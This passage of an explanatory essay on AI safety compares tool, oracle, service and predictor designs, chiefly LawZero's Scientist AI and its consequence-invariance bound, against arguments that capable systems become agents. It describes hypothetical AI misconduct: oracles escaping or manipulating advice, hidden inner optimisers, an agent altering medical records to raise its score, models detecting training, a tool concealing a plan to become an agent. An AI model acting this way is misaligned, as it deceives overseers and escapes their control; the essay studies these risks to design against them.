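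Neither design removes the oracle's agency. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, a superintelligent system that maximises its reward and would escape if escaping increased that reward. Their designs limit what the system can do or change what it gains from its actions. In Dung's terms, the oracle has little efficacy but remains goal-directed, so its safety depends on the restrictions working.

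In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a different remedy for manipulative advice, which is to score advice by what would happen if people followed it. Suppose compound A would help 60 of 100 patients, but doctors would follow a recommendation to use it only half the time. Compound B would help 50, and doctors would follow that recommendation 90% of the time. A system that maximises actual results will recommend B, because that would help 45 patients on average (0.9 × 50), while recommending A would help 30 (0.5 × 60). Any wording that makes doctors more likely to comply will also raise its score. A system that assumes its advice will be followed compares 60 with 50 and recommends A, and persuasive wording doesn't affect its score.

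But the score must reflect what would happen if any doctor followed the advice, which can differ from the results among doctors who did. If doctors mostly gave compound A to their healthier patients, it would look more effective than it was. A system trained on those results could raise its score by discouraging doctors with very sick patients from following its advice. Assigning treatments at random would prevent this. Drexler also warns that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may displace the best advice.

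### AI services

Drexler's main proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, replaces the single general system with many services that each perform a bounded task. Some develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task people want done.

Drexler applies this to medical research in response to an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer might steal resources, fill the environment with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one system to learn. Even a single treatment draws on many kinds of expertise, and developers could automate each of them separately.

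Drexler's outline of a service-based design system is for engineering, but the search for a kidney drug could work in much the same way:

1. A conversational service discusses the request with the team, and another turns it into a specification, such as a pill that blocks the enzyme and spares the liver.
2. A design service generates molecules, simulates their effects, scores them against the specification and tries again.
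3. Other services look for flaws in the best candidates and compare them with existing drugs.
4. People decide whether to fund the project, experiment on animals, begin clinical trials and prescribe the drug.
5. Developers use the results to improve the next version of each service.

The design service's task ends when it delivers its candidates. It does not need to secure a laboratory or persuade a regulator, and developers would penalize time spent on either if they selected for efficiency. The people who commission the work hold the wider goal of curing the disease. They have to take part anyway, because law and medical ethics require human oversight of experiments and treatment.

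Some of the services may be agents. For example, Drexler counts a driverless car's software as a service, and he accepts that some skills may require training in open-ended environments. He proposes keeping the goals of such agents bounded and avoiding building a single agent with a broad goal and every capability.

A collection of services might still behave as one agent. Many people in AI safety assumed it would, because they expected a group of rational agents to act like a single larger one. Drexler replies that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents, and that rational agents often fail to cooperate even when all would benefit. Developers can also make services compete or have one criticise another's proposals, and a client can consult either separately. A service that is a fixed function from inputs to outputs cannot negotiate a secret agreement with the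 others.

This is a good answer to the claim that services must merge into one agent, but it doesn't show that they never will. Drexler himself says that people could combine services into a fully general agent, and that the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". He expects developers to see smaller failures first and learn from them.

Management is probably the weakest point in Drexler's design. He expects AI to automate project management and resource allocation as well as technical work. Suppose a management service is rewarded for every drug that reaches patients, and can assign budgets and commission other services. It would have a long-term goal and many ways to pursue it, even if every service below it only designed molecules or checked them for flaws. Drexler proposes that the service suggest options and people choose among them. The design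 then depends on people continuing to make those choices, because nothing in the other services would prevent the management service from becoming an agent.

### The intelligence forklift

Barak compares a large predictor to a forklift that anyone with a goal can use. This design also separates the goal from most of the intelligence, but it doesn't require a person to make the decisions.

For the kidney disease, a chemist could describe the enzyme and ask a predictor trained on scientific papers and chemical databases to propose molecules. The predictor would generate probable continuations of the description. A separate program could estimate how well each molecule fitted the enzyme, and the chemist would choose which to make. An agent could replace the chemist and order the molecules itself, without any change to the predictor.

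A model trained on papers learns what chemists tend to propose, including their fashions and mistakes, so the molecule it finds most probable may not be the best one. Researchers can reduce this problem by training on the results of experiments. Gwern describes a simple program that learns from chemical structures labelled by whether they turned out to be useful drugs. The program then classifies new structures, and doctors run the trials and decide whether to give the drugs to patients.

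Predicting human text also means predicting people who pursue goals. Gwern writes that the danger of agency arising inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, showed how well it could imitate agents. If the prompt resembled the notes of a chemist who was hiding a side effect to save a project, an accurate continuation might hide it too, without the predictor needing to want the project to succeed. A colleague who read the notes might notice the omission, but a scaffold that acted on every line would carry out the chemist's plan.

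Barak concedes much of this in his answer to Gwern. He does not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he does not insist that a person must always supervise. His claim about specialisation is that it is hard to find a better way of turning computation into intelligence than training on static data, so large predictors will provide most of the intelligence even inside agents.

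That reply supports the division of labour, but it doesn't make the complete system safe. Gwern mainly argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and outcompete them in the market. If Barak is right that most of the intelligence comes from prediction, developers could still choose how much agency to add, and leave it out for tasks such as ranking molecules. They would also need a predictor that didn't adopt the goals of the people it had learned to imitate, which Bengio and colleagues hope to achieve with their Scientist AI.

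## Can a predictor be trained without acquiring goals?

If a dishonest chemist leaves a side effect out of their notes, a model that has learned to continue those notes will tend to leave it out too. A safer predictor would treat the notes as evidence and estimate how likely the side effect is and how likely the chemist was to hide it, instead of imitating the chemist. The Scientist AI is a design for such a predictor.

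In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed building such a predictor in two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain a fixed body of data. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The design limits affordances and removes goal-directedness, two of their three components of agency, but does not restrict the third, intelligence.

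In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a mathematical argument about one component, the Predictor. They want to prevent implicit agency, which they trace to ordinary training, in which models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the outputs that people like. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio recounts that some agents in 2026 coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them.

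The process has three stages:

1. Developers rewrite the training data so that most of it records who claimed what.
2. They train the Predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given those records.
3. A scaffold releases the Predictor's answers after checking whether they would cause harm.

### Recording who said what

The first stage sorts the data into facts and communication acts. Facts are direct measurements, proven statements, and the outputs of programs that someone has run. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If a company's researchers claim in a journal that a compound slows scarring in the kidney, the record states that they made the claim there and leaves open whether the compound works.

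LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched to develop the design, explains the idea in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The design treats the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as a fact, but "Red is the best color" as a record of what someone said. It also treats an instruction to ignore all previous instructions as a record that someone wrote those words, so the instruction should have less influence than it has on a language model trained to follow instructions.

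The Predictor still has to learn which claims are true. For every recorded claim, training includes the claim's truth as a latent variable, an unobserved factor that may help explain why the source made the claim. This explanation competes with others, such as the company's wish to sell the compound.

Suppose the compound has a 20% chance of working before anyone publishes. Researchers report a success with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it doesn't. After one reported success, the probability that it works is

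(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The probability that a second, independent team will also report a success is 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.3, or about 0.56. A model trained to imitate the literature learns this probability, but a team deciding whether to test the compound needs the probability that it works, which is 0.43. The Predictor should be able to give both, because "the compound works" and "a team reports that the compound works" are different statements.

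### Training towards one right answer

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. A prior gives every possible theory an initial weight, and the posterior adjusts these weights according to how well each theory explains the data. The prior favours short theories, since each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight.

Several theories often fit the data equally well, and ordinary training may settle on one of them. A Bayesian posterior keeps them all, and its prediction is their weighted average. If two equally weighted theories give a compound a 40% and a 0% chance of damaging the liver, the prediction is 20%. This matters for safety because a model that had settled on the second theory would report no risk.

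Training minimises a loss, a measure of error that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Each question therefore has one right probability, so the Predictor cannot choose between equally good answers based on what they would cause. Questions with impossible premises are an exception, because their probabilities are undefined and any answer fits. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed rejecting such questions so that a hidden goal could not influence the answers.

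Nobody can calculate the full posterior, so a neural network has to approximate it. Another model, the Explainer, proposes statements that may be relevant to a question, such as "the compound reaches the kidney." The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and can average over several sets of them to improve its answer.

The 2025 proposal also relies on synthetic data. It compares the task to Go, whose rules fit on a page, though playing well takes a large network and many simulated games. Once a system has a good theory, it can generate its own practice questions. More computing power should then bring its answers closer to the posterior, even without new data.

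The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a plan to persist from one answer to the next. A user who included the earlier conversation in each new question would weaken this protection.

### Checking answers before release

The scaffold filters the probabilities that the Predictor outputs. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the difference reaches a set threshold.

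LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user that estimate would lead to a harm the designers have listed. The scaffold therefore returns no prediction.

The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 30% would increase the log-odds by about 3.7.

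When releasing a forecast would affect the outcome, the scaffold, like an ordinary oracle, would look for a forecast that stayed correct after release. If several forecasts met that condition, the oracle might choose among them for reasons nobody could see, but the scaffold would have to follow written criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk.

So the system as a whole does take consequences into account. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the aim of avoiding harm is in code that people can inspect, and they want to keep such aims out of the network's learned parameters.

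### What the training must not reward

An ordinary oracle can earn its reward by making its own predictions come true. Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive. A developer may not train or select a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. This rules out:

- reinforcement learning that rewards particular future states of the world, including people's approval;
- choosing between saved versions of the Predictor according to their accuracy after release;
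- feeding the results of the Predictor's answers back into the same training run.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises a forecast for differing from the posterior, but not for predicting a bad event. Developers may also add observed results, as ordinary records, to the data for a later training run.

The rule restricts business decisions as well as algorithms. A company that released two versions and kept the one whose answers led to more sales would be selecting predictors for the consequences of their answers, even if it had trained each version according to the rule.

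Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider swapping futures that are equally likely under the prior, while keeping the past fixed and relabelling every question to match. A consequence-invariant training process must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, so it cannot favour one merely because of which future it brings about.

They illustrate the effect with a point that moves left or right along a line, where published predictions influence each step. A predictor with mirror symmetry cannot steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 in the mirrored situations. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry does not rule out all steering.

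The requirement also applies to the training process, not to the finished predictor, whose errors may be lopsided and so break the symmetry. It is hard to test from the outside whether the requirement is met, so a developer would probably have to show this from the design of the training objective.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Removing the reward for steering does not guarantee that training never produces a predictor that steers. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of that outcome:

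Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor is dangerous, in this sense, if using it behind the harm check would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above the designers' limit. The increase in log-odds is calculated from the posterior. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the theorem does not protect against it.

Bengio and colleagues define R_shell and C_bad by grouping predictors into bands with roughly the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialisation, before training. C_bad is the greatest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

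If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. In general, the initial dangerous share in each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad times R_shell. Since this holds in every band, it also holds for the average over all bands. The bound applies at every step of training, including steps long before the Predictor is accurate.

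The result is useful only if the two numbers are small enough. If training multiplied the dangerous share by a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Nobody can calculate either number for a real system, so the case for safety depends on the reasons for thinking they are small.

For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 10,000 replies, 100 to each of 100 users, to let the chatbot gradually harm them all. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

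But a neural network's errors are not independent, because it uses the same parameters for every answer. One mistaken generalisation, such as treating reassuring replies as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. The paper presents the calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio and colleagues respond to the concern about shared errors by arguing that training checks for consistency across paraphrases, implications and contradictions, so a systematic mistake would have to remain consistent across them. These checks would catch many mistakes, but a false belief can also be consistent.

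For C_bad, the reason is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if the same property that made a predictor dangerous also made it easier to train.

Researchers could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low by searching for dangerous predictors and finding many with similar losses. Failing to find any would be weaker evidence, because the search covers only a tiny part of the space. The bands that matter most are also hard to sample, since a randomly initialised network is almost never accurate.

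### A worked example

An appendix to the paper estimates how rare dangerous predictors are in an idealised case. A predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The arrow's length is the total error, which is the same for all predictors in a band, and its direction shows how the error is distributed. If every direction is equally likely, the arrows' tips are spread evenly over a sphere.

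Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, and errors in ten of them contribute to the harm. The harm score *v* is the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in those ten dimensions. On average, it is *b* = 10/1,000 = 0.01. Let a predictor count as dangerous if its score is at least 0.1, ten times the average. The probability of such a score is at most

exp(−(1,000/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))

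With *v* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.01,

D = 0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.2303 − 0.0858 = 0.1445

The bound is exp(−500 × 0.1445), or about 4 × 10⁻³², so random errors in this many dimensions hardly ever concentrate in ten particular dimensions.

This is the share for one harmful pattern, before training. The full bound adds three corrections to the exponent: one for the number of harmful patterns, one for any tendency of random initialisation to favour them, and one for accidental concentration during training. Bengio and colleagues expect the first and third to be of the same order as the number of harm-relevant dimensions. If the first and third were each 10 and the second were zero, the exponent would rise from −72 to −52, and the bound would still be about 2 × 10⁻²³.

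The result is far more sensitive to the assumption that all directions are equally likely. Some directions are flat, meaning errors along them barely affect the loss, so predictors with the same loss can deviate further along them. According to the paper, its estimate weakens if the harmful errors lie in flat directions.

Suppose training penalises squared errors in the ten harmful dimensions less heavily than errors elsewhere, perhaps because the relevant questions come up less often. If the penalty is a quarter as large, a predictor can err twice as far in those dimensions for the same loss. Stretching the sphere accordingly gives these results:

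| Penalty in the harmful dimensions | Typical harm score | Bound on the dangerous share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| A quarter as large | 0.04 | 0.7% |
| A tenth as large | 0.09 | 98% |

When the penalty is a tenth as large, the typical predictor is already close to the danger threshold, so the bound is useless. If training ignored the harmful dimensions completely, the loss would not limit errors in them.

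A real predictor answers far more than 1,000 questions, which helps. With a million dimensions, ten of them still harmful, the penalty would have to be about 10,000 times smaller before the typical score came near 0.1. But questions about a rare kind of harm could well be about 10,000 times rarer than ordinary questions.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give substantial weight to the questions the harm check relies on. This is the right kind of remedy, and if the harmful dimensions carry a heavier penalty than the others, the spherical estimate is too pessimistic. But the developers would have to know which questions to include, and a harm nobody thought to ask about could still lie in a flat direction.

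### Could a goal hide inside an accurate predictor?

An inner optimiser is a process inside a trained network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Training might produce one because search is useful for prediction. For example, a network that forecasts a strong chess player's moves has to work out which moves are good. The worry is that such a search could come to serve a goal in the world.

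In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that training a predictor disfavors hidden goals. A theory that contains an agent with its own goals takes more bits to write down, so the prior gives it less weight. They also argued that planning a takeover uses computation the network needs for its predictions, so the predictions should be less accurate.

Pursuing a hidden goal may take fewer extra resources than this suggests. An accurate predictor already needs detailed models of people who scheme, and a goal that reused those models might add little. A hidden planner could also leave most answers alone and plan only when an answer might serve its goal.

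The 2026 paper replies that its bound covers errors from an inner optimiser as well as ordinary mistakes. In either case, the predictor has to make a coordinated set of errors to cause serious harm. This is mathematically correct, but an inner optimiser makes it harder to believe that R_shell and C_bad are small, because one goal could coordinate thousands of answers. If the search process that served the goal also improved accuracy, training would favour it without rewarding harm.

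Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for this problem by comparing predictors with similar losses and testing whether anything visible to the training algorithm, such as the size of its updates, predicts which ones are dangerous. If something does, training might be accidentally favoring dangerous predictors. The test would need a measurable proxy for danger so that researchers could run it without waiting for actual harm.

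The posterior might also assign high probability to the hypothesis that a malicious agent produced some of the data. That would not make the posterior malicious, just as suspecting someone of murder does not make a detective a murderer. A Predictor that matched the posterior would assign high probability to the harms such an agent causes, so the scaffold would withhold more answers.

A network may also hold beliefs that its answers do not show. The Explainer is meant to reveal them. For any claim in the data, one of its explanations must be that the claim is true. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each statement in an explanation, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A plausible explanation that doesn't support the answer should therefore raise the loss.

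This works only for beliefs that the system can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal representations might never be expressed as statements, and they call the problem only partly solved. They argue that the guarantee doesn't depend on a full solution, because a hidden belief becomes dangerous only when it leads to coordinated errors. The safety argument therefore depends again on those errors being rare.

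### Limited computation and an unfinished first stage

The bound is needed because real training stops before the Predictor matches the posterior. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match it, and the system would be safe if a harm check based on the posterior were adequate.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to a visually impaired person's search for the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can measure the height of any place they visit and guess where other mountains might be, but can never be sure they have found them all. Similarly, training may miss an excellent theory, or find it and get the details wrong. The researchers propose giving the system every theory that scientists have already suggested, so that it at least doesn't overlook those.

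They also propose safety margins. If the developers accept a 5% probability of harm and the Predictor's estimates may be off by 2 percentage points, the scaffold should release only answers with an estimated risk below 3%. If the estimates may be off by 5 points, it can release nothing. The system therefore becomes less useful as its errors grow, and the margin protects people only if the developers know how large the errors are.

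The promise that confident errors become rare also applies to the questions a system typically receives, but an agent that tries plan after plan until one passes the harm check will find the exceptions more often than chance would suggest. The 2025 proposal therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no external filter can guarantee the safety of a powerful AI system, and therefore that intelligence and judgment cannot be separated in this way.

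The first stage, rewriting the sources, is less developed than the rest. The 2026 paper states what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. Developers would have to rewrite an enormous amount of text, probably with the help of another model. If that model recorded a false claim as a fact, the Predictor would learn from it as if someone had measured it. An attacker who could influence the rewriting might introduce such errors on purpose.

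Even a perfect rewriting would leave the Predictor's training data with far more claims than facts. Few statements outside science and mathematics would be marked as true. The Predictor might then learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "people would say X", which would bring back the imitation that the design is meant to avoid.

Bengio and colleagues expect the truth of a claim to explain what people say about it more simply than the alternatives do. If a compound works, that single fact helps to explain successful trials, favourable papers and doctors' recommendations in several languages. This argument is persuasive for a compound that researchers can test, but less so for a belief that nearly everyone shares and nobody has checked, because a shared mistake would explain what people say just as well.

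The paper treats this as an assumption to test. Researchers could ask a trained Predictor matched pairs of questions, one about a claim and one about what people say about it, and see whether the answers differ when they should. They could also check whether its answers stay consistent when the questions are paraphrased or translated.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers one danger, that the Predictor itself behaves as if it had a harmful goal. It doesn't cover isolated accidental errors, deliberate misuse, or questions designed to trick the system. It also doesn't cover interactions between several Predictors, or a prior or dataset that someone has manipulated so that even the correct posterior leads to harm.

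Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of 1,000 released answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the effects accumulate. The total increase is 10, which turns a probability of one in a million into about 2%, even though every answer might pass its own check. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the harm check keeps the total risk acceptable when it uses the true posterior, and leave developers to establish this for each use. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may be wrong in a medical emergency.

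The most important omission is agents built on top of the Predictor. A scaffold could take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to reject the harmful ones. The complete system would be an agent even if the Predictor was not, and the theorem does not cover its safety.

Using a predictor for scientific research shows how gradually it can become an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using the system to choose experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories about the kidney drug are equally likely. An experiment would provide no information about which is right if both predict the same result, but it would provide one bit if they predict opposite results with certainty. A generator would propose informative experiments, and people could carry them out.

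This requires no reinforcement learning from the real world, but the generator still selects actions for their effects, even if the only effect is knowledge. A sufficiently capable generator might score well by interfering with the source of its information. The proposal addresses this risk by having the system reason about a world that its own computations cannot affect, and by checking each experiment for harm.

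The 2026 paper also allows a system to search databases or run programs, as long as this helps it answer the current question and does not train the Predictor to steer events. Training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would remove the consequence-invariance that the argument depends on.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero began work in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety paper in July, presents the Predictor as a way to monitor other AI systems and speed up research. It also describes agentic extensions as a current research direction, so LawZero is working on systems the guarantee does not cover.

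The published work is still mostly theoretical. LawZero's research list in November 2026 contained the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and one experimental paper, none of which reports a trained Predictor. The July safety paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any. The list omits that paper, so it is incomplete and there may be other results.

The experimental paper studied existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish blanking from noise. Because developers sometimes blank out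 activity during training, a model might be able to use such signals to recognise that it is being trained. That would matter for any safety test, but the experiment doesn't show whether a Predictor would lack goals.

In the short term, LawZero plans to fine-tune existing language models to act as harm checks, while the full design would train a Predictor from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest an intermediate experiment, in which researchers would continue training a pretrained language model with rewritten data and the new objective, then measure whether it reasoned more accurately and behaved more safely than a conventional model. Since this model would already have learned to imitate people, any goals it showed might come from its earlier training, and a good result would not establish the guarantee for a Predictor trained from scratch.

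## Does solving hard problems require goal-directed action?

A predictor without goals can replace agents only if it can solve the problems people would otherwise give to agents. Gwern argues that a system reasons and learns better when it can choose its own actions. Soares argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects will behave as if it wants to finish them. Armstrong argues that a good enough tool would advise its users to turn it into an agent.

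### Choosing what to find out

Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent than tools because agents can decide which data to collect, how long to think about a question, which software to run and which experiment to try next. Some data are far more informative than others, so a system that can pick the most informative data should learn more from the same effort.

Gwern takes some of the evidence from statistics. In an ordinary clinical trial, researchers set the number of patients in advance. In a sequential trial, they check results as they come in and can often stop after a fraction of that number. Researchers can also compare several treatments more efficiently by assigning more patients to the ones that prove hardest to assess.

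A small example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the team working on the kidney drug has 1,024 concentrations of a compound, numbered from weakest to strongest. The strongest blocks the enzyme, and the team wants to find the weakest one that does. Each test shows whether one concentration blocks the enzyme, and if it does, all stronger ones do too.

If the team has to choose all its tests in advance, it needs 1,023. Without a test of concentration 300, for example, it could not tell whether the weakest effective concentration was 300 or 301, because every other test would give the same result in either case.

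If the team can choose each test based on the last result, ten tests are enough. The team starts with concentration 512. If that works, the answer is between 1 and 512, so the team tests 256 next. If 256 fails, the answer is between 257 and 512, and the next test is 384. This method, called binary search, halves the number of candidates with each test, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the tenth leaves only one.

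The team could also run its tests in batches and look at the results after each batch. A batch of *m* − 1 tests divides the remaining candidates into *m* equal groups and shows which group contains the answer. To narrow 1,024 candidates to one in *r* batches, the team needs *mʳ* = 1,024 and runs *r*(*m* − 1) tests in total.

| Batches | Tests per batch | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
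| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Checking the results once partway through saves 94% of the tests. A tool could recommend the first 31 tests, wait for people to run them, and then recommend the next 31. If each batch takes a day, this takes two days, while binary search takes ten. So a team can get most of the benefit of adapting without giving a program control of the laboratory. That would be much harder if the task needed thousands of batches, or if each result required a response within a second.

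The size of the advantage also depends on which questions the team can ask. If the team could ask about each binary digit of the answer's position, ten questions chosen in advance would be enough. But no laboratory test can reveal whether the weakest effective concentration is at an odd-numbered position, so the team has to choose each test based on earlier results.

### Adapting without a preference

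Binary search uses each result to choose the next step, but it has no preference about the world. If the compound worked only at concentration 1,000, which was far too toxic for patients, the program would report 1,000 and stop. An agent trying to produce a usable drug would modify the molecule or try another one. The program would also run the same tests if the team had lost interest in the compound, because it doesn't represent the value of the answer. It would therefore fail the devaluation test for goal-directed behaviour.

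A more sophisticated program could choose the tests that would most reduce its uncertainty, like the experiment generator proposed for the Scientist AI. As long as it can only choose among the 1,023 tests, it cannot change the answer.

If the program can also control the equipment, it could heat the sample until the enzyme stopped working. Every concentration would then appear to block the enzyme, and the program would be certain of its result only because it had ruined the sample. Even a program whose only goal is to find something out can therefore do damage, so its developers need to limit the actions it can take to do so.

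Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include attention mechanisms, which let a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. These mechanisms have greatly improved machine translation and image recognition. But a network can adapt its computation by giving one word more weight than another without having preferences about anything outside itself. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore supports the usefulness of adaptive computation but doesn't show that capable systems need goals in the world.

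Gwern would object to such a firm line, because many layers separate an algorithm from its environment, and the algorithm can do more when it controls more of them. Even a route planner affects the world if enough drivers follow its directions. If it sends each driver the fastest way, it may fill some roads until everyone's journey takes longer. A planner that took this into account would give better advice, but it would also be choosing advice for its effect on traffic. The boundary is gradual, as Gwern thinks, but developers can still choose how much control to give a system. How much capability they lose by limiting that control depends on the task.

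### Is an agent never worse than a tool?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent's best strategy must score at least as high as a tool's. The agent can use any strategy open to the tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer, and it can do better when acting helps.

This is correct for the best possible strategies, but developers get whatever strategy their training finds. Gwern therefore adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to benefit from exploration.

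Suppose a tool scores 70 points on every task. An agent could do the same, or it could try an unfamiliar action that always scores 80 points (with probability 0.2) or always scores 50 (with probability 0.8). Trying the action once reveals which score it gives. On that first task, the agent expects 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56 points, 14 fewer than the tool. Afterwards, it can repeat the action if it scored 80 and otherwise return to scoring 70, so it expects 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72 points per task. That is two more than the tool, so the agent needs seven more tasks to make up its expected loss.

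An agent that knew these odds and had only five tasks would not experiment, so it would do as well as the tool. But an agent has to learn such odds, and it can do worse than the tool while it is learning.

The proof also requires the agent to pursue what its users actually want, which is one of the conditions Gwern doesn't list. Suppose developers score a system by how many patients' medical records show stable kidneys. A tool can raise that number only by recommending better treatments, but an agent with access to the records can also change them. The agent's best available score is at least as high as the tool's, as the proof shows, but patients are no better off if the agent gets that score by changing their records.

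Another condition concerns training, because developers have to use data and computing power to teach a system how to act, and they could have used both to make its predictions more accurate. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, so teaching a system to act may take a lot of both. Other people must also treat the two systems alike. A hospital might give patient data to a program that can only display a result, but withhold it from one that can send messages. Even if the second program would never send any, the hospital might have no way to verify that.

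Even if all these conditions hold, an agent never doing worse than a tool doesn't mean that agency is necessary. For example, both can add up a column of numbers equally well. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the two are equal in intelligence. To show that hard problems require agency, Gwern would need a problem that an agent can solve and a tool can't, however much data and computing power the tool's developers give it.

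### Overcoming obstacles

Soares thinks long projects require goal-directed action. In 2023, when language models still did poorly at them, he argued that this weakness and the models' apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact.

Soares considers it close to a contradiction for a system to succeed at long tasks without wanting anything. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, not feelings. In this sense, a system wants a result if it repeatedly brings that result about despite all kinds of interference. Long projects require this behaviour because they run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. During drug development, for example, a supplier may go out of business, or a promising molecule may dissolve badly. To finish the project anyway, a system must notice the obstacle, find a way round it and continue towards the same result.

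The argument is persuasive largely because of how it defines wanting, which is close to Dung's weak form of goal-directedness. By that definition, a chess program wants checkmate because it reaches checkmate against many different defences. But it can only overcome obstacles on the board, and does nothing to stop someone from switching it off. A system can be extremely persistent within a very small domain, and how dangerous its wanting is depends on which obstacles it can recognise and act on.

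Critics asked Soares for predictions that would set his view apart. One expected that models would soon write good novels with foreshadowing while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, and that most real-world agency would come from the scaffold. Another participant replied that nobody could yet define "tool-like" precisely enough to settle such a bet, and that most of the disagreement came from this. A third proposed asking whether a system has preferences about the outside world that don't depend on its instructions. A calculator has no such preferences, even when it is part of a larger machine that has them.

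That last point matters for Soares's argument because, although the drug project needs something that overcomes obstacles, this doesn't have to be the AI. When the supplier closes, the researchers can ask the tool for another source, so the persistence comes from the team.

| Task | What counts as success | What provides new information | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A valid proof | Failed attempts and a proof checker | Adaptive search |
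| Finding the weakest effective concentration | A correct number | Laboratory tests | Adaptive search, with tests that people can run |
| Developing a drug | Patients who recover | Trials, suppliers and regulators | Steering, which people can do with advice from a tool |
| Driving a taxi | A passenger who has arrived | Traffic, from one moment to the next | Steering by whatever drives the car |

The first two tasks need only a correct answer. The other two require a change in the world, so a person or a system has to keep choosing actions that bring it about. People can do this for a drug, because they usually have days or weeks between decisions. A driverless taxi needs decisions so often that a person making them would be driving it.

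So Soares's argument is strongest for tasks with many surprises and little time to respond. It is also stronger if a project becomes so complicated that people approve each step without understanding it, because although they would still be acting, the tool would in effect be choosing the project's direction.

### A tool that recommends an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong gives another reason a tool might lead to an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible, and one of them is the tool itself. If the tool is smart enough, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal.

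For example, the tool might estimate that the kidney team has a 20% chance of finding a drug if its chemists carry out a written plan, and a 35% chance if the software orders the experiments itself and adapts to their results. If the tool ranks plans only by their chance of success, it will put the second plan first. It can do this without any desire to become an agent, just as a route planner can recommend a motorway without any desire to travel on one.

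The plan doesn't have to mention agents openly. Armstrong suggests that it might involve copying the tool's software into another system, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. If the tool's programming gave it preferences of its own, the tool might also conceal this part of the plan.

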